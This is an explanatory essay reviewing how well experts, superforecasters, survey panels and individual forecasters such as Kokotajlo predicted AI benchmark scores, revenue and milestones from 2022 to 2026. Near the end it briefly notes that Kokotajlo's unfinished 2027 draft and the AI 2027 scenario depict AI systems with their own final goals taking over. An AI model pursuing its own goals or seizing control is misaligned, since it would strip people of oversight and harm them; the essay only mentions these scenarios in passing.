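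The expert group was also unusual. It included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, along with people who study catastrophic risk in general. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in it worry about AI. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were willing to spend months debating human extinction, and they may not think like the rest of their professions.

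### What they expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI benchmarks. Two were about scores on MATH and MMLU. The third was about QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on passages several thousand words long, and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs for six hard problems over two days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

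| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' in every row, but they were still poor. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 (lower is better). Answering 50 percent each time would have scored 0.25.

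The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same advance in language models raised all four scores, so the outcomes were not independent. Counted as one event, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four. Four independent outcomes would have favoured the experts by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI better.

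Both groups also made their last forecasts by October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and could not revise them afterwards.

### Olympiad gold

The Olympiad result, on which Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly disagreed in 2021, was the biggest surprise of the four. In July 2025 OpenAI announced, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison republished, that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points, exactly the score a human contestant needed for gold. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and OpenAI said it had not built the model specially for the Olympiad, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. A version of Google's Gemini also solved five of the six problems.

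An IMO medal is hard to forecast because it can depend on which six problems the organisers choose. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out that the gold threshold depends only on how well the human contestants do, and AI systems find different problems hard. If one more of the problems had been hard for AI systems, both companies would have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent would have looked excellent. Still, there had been a sign that gold was within reach, because a Google DeepMind system had finished one point short the year before.

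Forecasters who could keep updating their predictions came much closer. Before Minerva's result, the Metaculus crowd expected AI to win gold at the International Math Olympiad in about ten years. In mid-2022, after the result, it expected gold in about seven. A later Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), drew 21 forecasters, whose median at one point before the contest was December 2025. That question was stricter because it required a publicly available model, and OpenAI did not plan to release its own for several months.

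Not every crowd underestimated AI. Open Philanthropy checked where the actual results in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress fell within the crowd's forecasts. If a crowd is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, about a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of its forecast distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. Across all the questions, the results did not differ detectably from that pattern. Some forecasts were far off, but not all in the same direction.

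### Level on everything else

The experts led on AI, but not across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. On the full set, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

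The typical individual forecaster did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

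Climate technology gave the opposite result to AI, because both groups expected too much and the experts were further off.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. They may simply have been optimistic about technology in their own fields, as people who choose a field tend to be, and AI progressed fast enough to match that optimism. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to doubt that the experts' lead on AI came entirely from knowing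 more about it.

The even overall result is also weak evidence about skill at forecasting AI, because only four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks. A few more covered other indicators of AI progress, but most were about different subjects.

### Why the superforecasters missed by more

Superforecasters are known for starting from how often similar things have happened and moving away from that only for good reason. The success of the no-change rule shows why this caution suits most questions, but on AI benchmarks it would produce forecasts that were too low.

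The tournament's teams wrote summaries of their discussions, and Hadshar has collected them. The summaries contain this kind of reasoning, but they are indirect evidence because they concern dates for advanced AI rather than test scores, and experts contributed to them as well as superforecasters. Teams that leaned towards late dates noted that past predictions of advanced AI had done poorly, and mentioned Kurzweil. They thought people impressed by recent progress were giving too much weight to a few years. They also argued that the last stretch might be the hardest, that developers might run out of training data, and that making systems bigger might stop improving them.

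The history of other new benchmarks would have been a better guide to test scores than Kurzweil's failed predictions, which are a reasonable guide to predictions of human-level AI. One reader of Steinhardt's first results recalled that the best score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, rose from 7 to 49 percent within a year of the test's publication. The best score on MATH then rose from 7 to 50 percent in about the same time. A forecaster relying on base rates from earlier benchmarks could have expected a large jump.

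Unfamiliarity with the field clearly affected the superforecasters' early forecasts. In the first stage, they put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55 percent, although Minerva had already reached 50 percent. Steinhardt attributes this to them missing the Minerva result, which came out close to the first deadline. They may also have run out of time. The AI experts had heard of the result, and some may have known much more. One participant had seen GPT-4's MMLU score months before it was public and skipped the MMLU question for that reason.

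By the final stage, the news had spread. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably but still ended below the experts. The remaining gap must have come more from how they interpreted the news than from not having heard it.

Participants may also have understood the questions differently, and their answers about advanced AI show signs of confusion. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, but a 3 percent chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The AI experts made the same mistake, with 15 and 5 percent.

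Questions about test scores leave less room for different readings, though there was some dispute over MATH. In August 2023 researchers reported a score of 84.3 percent by letting GPT-4 write and run code, and people commenting on Steinhardt's results disagreed about whether the Metaculus question allowed that. But the superforecasters fell further behind the experts on MMLU, a plain multiple-choice exam, than on MATH, so different readings of the questions probably explain little of the gap on benchmarks.

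Reliance on base rates and unfamiliarity with the field are the better-supported explanations. They are hard to separate because someone who doesn't follow a field has little except base rates to go on.

The experts' forecasts need as much care to interpret, because so few AI specialists answered some of the questions. Hadshar gives the numbers for a question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

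| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% |
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% |

The AI experts' median probability of AGI by 2030 was 9 percent, three times that of experts as a whole, but the two groups hardly differed on 2050. Only five AI experts answered, so a single participant could have changed their median considerably. Nine AI experts also forecast when a system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other trials, and their median date was 2046. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and they gave about a 5 percent chance of such a system before 2035.

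### Accuracy and views on danger

The tournament's designers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

When the first questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

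This result rules out a strong link but not a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be significant. If half of the variation in people's accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would be measured as about 0.14 on average and would often not be significant. Because most of the resolved questions were not about AI benchmarks, somebody who foresaw the rise in MATH scores but misjudged the price of hydrogen could also get an average score.

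The risk estimates are noisy too. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, produced figures about a million times lower than people who gave it as a percentage. One of the institute's researchers thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even so, this noise would also push the correlations towards zero.

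In the journal version of the tournament's findings, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Worried and unworried people may therefore have expected much the same by 2024, in which case the outcomes by then could hardly favour either group.

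Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. They also found that strong proponents overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run. But the same pattern of forecasts would appear if people agreed about how capable AI will be in two years and sincerely disagreed about what very capable AI would do.

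However, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Nobody knows yet whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range judgement, but the institute is testing this. The skill may partly reflect how common a person's own views are, since people find it easier to predict opinions they share.

The next large batch of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030. If he has affirmed by then that AGI exists, the experts' forecast of 9 percent will get a Brier score of 0.83 and the superforecasters' 1 percent a score of 0.98. If he has not, both scores will be below 0.01. The Forecasting Research Institute has also had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds.

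## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 by two large panels

Two groups of forecasters, both larger than the 2022 tournament's, have made predictions about AI since ChatGPT came out. One group, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, made predictions about a single year. The other is a panel of several hundred experts who answer new questions every month.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 that invited people to forecast several signs of AI progress for December 31, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey had 421 respondents after filtering.

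Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to an analysis by Epoch AI, 73 percent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90 percent by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most respondents therefore count as proponents of near-term AI risk.

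Five questions asked forecasters to predict the best AI score on different benchmarks. RE-Bench contains open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs in Python software, and Cybench uses problems from professional hacking contests. OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check.

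| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. They were somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified, too low for OSWorld and much too low for Cybench. Overall, they were far more accurate than either group's benchmark forecasts in the 2022 tournament, although forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting two or three.

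Respondents also had some luck with the timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2 percent to about 24 percent. That already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. The overall median of 40 percent was accurate in large part because of people who answered later.

On Cybench, the organisers had told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for an OpenAI model. Many respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were working hard to raise this particular score, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch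 AI thinks those arguments were sound and is puzzled that the result was not closer to 90 percent.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison covers a narrow range of opinion, since four-fifths of the later group still expected HLMI by 2040. Someone with a long timeline may also forecast high benchmark scores. The disagreement between Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, is mostly about how much progress towards HLMI a high benchmark score indicates.

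### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

The survey's other questions were about events other than benchmark results. Four were about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models would be without safeguards.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk reaches "medium" | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reaches "high" | Medium | 30% | Yes |
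| Persuasion risk reaches "high" | Medium | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy risk reaches "medium" | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the three risk questions that have resolved, the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. Respondents argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's "high" rating also covered models that could help someone with basic training create a known threat.

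That score depends on the organisers' judgement call to resolve the weapons question. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues planned to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it rated such risks, which would have made the average 0.14.

The largest forecasting error was on revenue. The three companies' combined annualized revenue (their current rate of sales, scaled up to a full year) was almost double the median forecast. Some forecasters may have predicted the year's actual sales instead, which would be lower. But of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the year's actual sales.

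An outdated starting figure explains more of the error. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the newer figure, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Sales grew almost fivefold in a year, which even people who expected AI to advance unusually fast did not expect.

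The respondents, however, overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public concern. Some thought that job losses and fears about safety would make it a leading national worry in 2025, but the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem rose by only about 0.2 percentage points. Epoch AI suggests that people who work on a technology tend to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. The question also misses people who are worried about AI but name another problem first, such as the cost of living.

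### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public the same questions.

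Members have more reason to try hard than people who answer an ordinary survey. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The panel differs somewhat from the group of people the institute invited. Those with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of invitees but 28 percent of respondents, while employees of the leading AI labs made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents. The institute weights the answers to adjust for both differences. This hardly changes the results, though weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

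The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey, in which the institute asked members how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. Once enough capability questions have resolved, the institute will be able to compare members' accuracy with their answers about risk, as it did for the 2022 tournament.

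### Four professions, one forecast

Computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts. The institute compared each pair of these groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20.

This counts against the common belief that economists expect little from AI and company staff expect a lot. However, the comparison included only 60 to 120 people from each profession, so it could have missed modest differences. Many of the economists had published on AI or attended conferences about it, so they may expect more from it than economists in general.

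Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a sister survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, somewhat above most official forecasts. Forecasts differed much less between groups than within them. People disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expected very capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they expected it at different times.

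Forecasts were similar across professions, but individual experts disagreed considerably. A quarter of LEAP's experts thought generative AI would assist with at most 9 percent of American work hours in 2030, and another quarter expected at least 30 percent.

### The disputed scenario question

The panel's best-known result came from a question that many members may have misread. The first survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance.

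But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel's own members would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030, not for a probability. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how much a panel member's forecast of the vote can differ from the chance that member gives rapid progress. Suppose a member expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent to choose it if progress is not. If that member gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, the best forecast of the vote is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. On the same assumptions, a member who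 forecasts a vote of 23 percent gives rapid progress only about a 4 percent chance.

Nobody knows how many panel members answered the question as written. One of them, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it, and staff at the Forecasting Research Institute had described it wrongly. The institute corrected the wording, and its *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of members to choose "rapid". The institute defended the design by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a result it can score.

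Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that even the "slow" scenario has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, and that members had no slower option. The sister survey asked for probabilities directly, and the average economist in it gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress. That answer is easier to interpret than LEAP's, but the economists were also limited to three scenarios, and the least ambitious was still fairly ambitious.

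### How the panel's forecasts have done

Most of the panel's questions are about 2027 or later. On most of the questions that have already been resolved, or nearly resolved, the forecasts were too low.

Todd, who is a member of the panel, reported several of the outcomes in October 2026.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% | Too low |
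| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | Experts 20% | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September 2026 | Brier score 0.64 |
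| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 | Public too low, others unresolved |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |

Both panels forecast FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents forecast 40 percent, and LEAP's experts, asked about half a year later, forecast 31 percent. However, AI Digest had shown people a starting score of 24 percent, an estimate based on OpenAI's own report on o3, while LEAP had shown them 19 percent, the best score Epoch AI had measured itself. At least three-quarters of LEAP's experts gave median forecasts below the actual score. Superforecasters' forecasts were close to the experts', and the public's were lower than both.

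The later FrontierMath scores are from a new version of the benchmark, for which Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model cannot score on a problem whose stated answer is wrong, so the same model could score lower on the old version. In the most extreme case, if no model could have scored on any of the corrected problems before, 94 percent on the new version would correspond to only about 52 percent on the old one. That would be close to what the experts forecast for the end of 2027, but more than a year early. The correction does not affect the forecast for 2025, which was too low even on the original problems.

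LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) consists of difficult programming-contest problems. The experts forecast a score of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed in December 2025, and Todd puts the best score at the end of that year at 53 percent. The set had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven points. A set this small can exaggerate a jump, but the experts had expected that jump to take five years.

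The forecasts of AI-assisted work hours missed because they started from a figure that was too low. Forecasters saw an estimate of 2 percent of work hours for late 2024 and expected it to double. The economists who had produced that estimate later revised it to about 4.1 percent. AI-assisted hours grew by about 40 percent from the revised figure, so the forecasters overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

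Experts who gave a high chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, published a computer-checked solution 20 months after that claim. A skeptical expert instead quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

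### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of three hours succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks that take an expert three hours.

From April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP surveyed experts and superforecasters about the best 80 percent time horizon at the end of that year. The best was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth that the experts and superforecasters expected by December had happened within a few weeks.

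The experts' median was also lower than extrapolating the trend would have suggested. It implied growth from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, or a factor of about 3.2 a year. In its 2025 white paper, the institute judged that time horizons were probably growing by a factor of four to ten a year. Continuing that trend would have given roughly 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of 2026. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

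Knowing the benchmark well did not prevent forecasting errors. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher revisited forecasts of AI's software skills for 2026, made on January 14, that already seemed much too conservative by February.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd has used results like these to rank the forecasters. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its fast pace of AI progress, projected that the largest AI company would earn less in September 2026 than Anthropic actually did.

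The published LEAP medians support only part of this ranking. The public did worst on both FrontierMath and the time horizon, but superforecasters were close to the experts on FrontierMath and beat them by a tenth of an hour on the time horizon. The evidence that superforecasters do worse than AI experts comes more from the 2022 tournament. Company leaders did not answer the panel's questions, so their place in the ranking depends on which of their public remarks Todd compared with events.

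Todd also had a stake in the result. In a March 2025 article, he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress makes that article look better. But he is open about his own misses, and says he joined the panel in August 2025 and made his forecasts in a hurry.

One of those misses may be smaller than he thinks. He writes that he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026. But LEAP asked about January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so he was probably forecasting the score for the end of 2025, which was about 41 percent.

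Todd's article came out in October 2026, when forecasts for the end of that year could already have proved too low but few could yet have proved too high. He suspects his own prediction of $225 billion in AI company revenue was too optimistic, but it can't count as a miss until the year ends. The forecasts for the end of 2025 are a fairer sample, and those for FrontierMath and work hours were too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

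He gives two reasons for his errors that probably apply to others. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forecast as if scores rose by a steady number of points. When a benchmark is new and hard, going from 2 to 4 percent can take about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so small early gains can be followed by large ones.

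### Superforecasters move towards the experts

In mid-2025, superforecasters expected less AI progress than the experts in 26 percent of LEAP's early forecasts and more in only 4 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. The gap was wide for driverless taxis. The median expert forecast that they would provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster forecast 8 percent.

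Nine months later the institute repeated a question about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average barely changed. Most participants changed their forecasts little, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point.

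By spring 2026, the superforecasters had come to expect two AI milestones slightly sooner than the experts did. Their median date for an AI with an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They also expected that by 2047 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, while the experts expected this by 2050. For this question, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

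The AGI dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60 percent chance by 2065. Without that condition, the date by which they give AGI a 50 percent chance would be later, somewhere between those two years.

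## The record of people who warned of danger soon, and of AI company leaders

Surveys and panels report medians, which don't show how well any one person did. Several people who warn that AI could soon become dangerous have put their names to predictions with dates, and so have the heads of AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the best record among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's is much more mixed, and the company leaders' best-known predictions mostly gave dates that were too early.

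### Kokotajlo's story about 2022 to 2026

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes from *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a story he posted online that August, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it one year at a time from 2022 to 2026, treating the events he had invented for each year as true when he imagined the next. He expected real events to depart from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later criticized him for its errors to show a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

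| Chapter | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 | Right |
| 2022 | The leading models handle images as well as text | ChatGPT handled only text at first | Too early |
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within about a year | OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion, against training costs above $100 million | Right |
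| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 | Too late |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse and the factories were late | Too early |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's program Cicero did so in late 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI | Too late |
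| 2025 | Companies gain more from letting models run longer than from making them bigger | This became the main source of progress | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful paid work | Programming assistants became a large business | Right |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories with rival censorship and propaganda | It has not | Too early |

Jonny Spicer graded the chapters for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Of 35 claims, Spicer marked 19 as completely correct, nine as partly correct or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. The share marked completely correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before. Williams cites this check in support of Kokotajlo, but Spicer spent only about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them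 to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on another scenario.

Graders can also disagree about the facts. Spicer listed the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive successes. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo about the story, counted that claim as a miss because companies trained some bigger models that year.

*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo made his predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and several such programs can check one another's work. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right. He was also sometimes right for the wrong reason. He expected companies to create agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks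 on their own) by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research instead.

The largest errors were in the predictions about society. In the story, political factions have their own versions of the internet by 2026, and a Mormon-led coalition runs its own email service and social network. Kokotajlo now says he was probably wrong about AI propaganda, though he thinks nobody outside the bot farms and platforms knows how much of it there is. Spicer also thought the technical claims were more accurate than the social ones.

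The story underestimated what AI could do. In the 2025 chapter, AI systems can come up with helpful research ideas only by luck, and none proves a theorem in 2026. Two of the Millennium Prize problems were actually solved in 2026, with AI doing much of the work.

Kokotajlo later explained that he had meant the story to end badly, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He noticed that readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had found the published chapters plausible, without seeing where he thought they led. People can therefore agree on five years of capability forecasts and disagree completely about the sixth. The story's accuracy so far is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood how language models would develop, but much weaker evidence about a takeover, which the published chapters don't include.

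### The most likely year and the median year

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a longer scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode) for this to happen, but their medians were later. Many readers took the title as a forecast that it would happen in 2027.

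Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 13 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 percent thinly over later years. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 31 percent. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 percent. The mode tends to come before the median when a forecaster thinks AGI might be close but could also take decades.

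When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Several newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says they compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two or three years.

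A scenario also contains far more detail than a forecast, and each detail makes the whole less likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan 2026), Lifland said the scenario's authors chose what they thought most likely for the main developments, then had to fill in particulars they considered improbable. They gave their description of the AI's final goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. It would be unfair to mark the scenario wrong because such a detail fails, but the authors can't claim much credit for details that come true unless they also count the failures.

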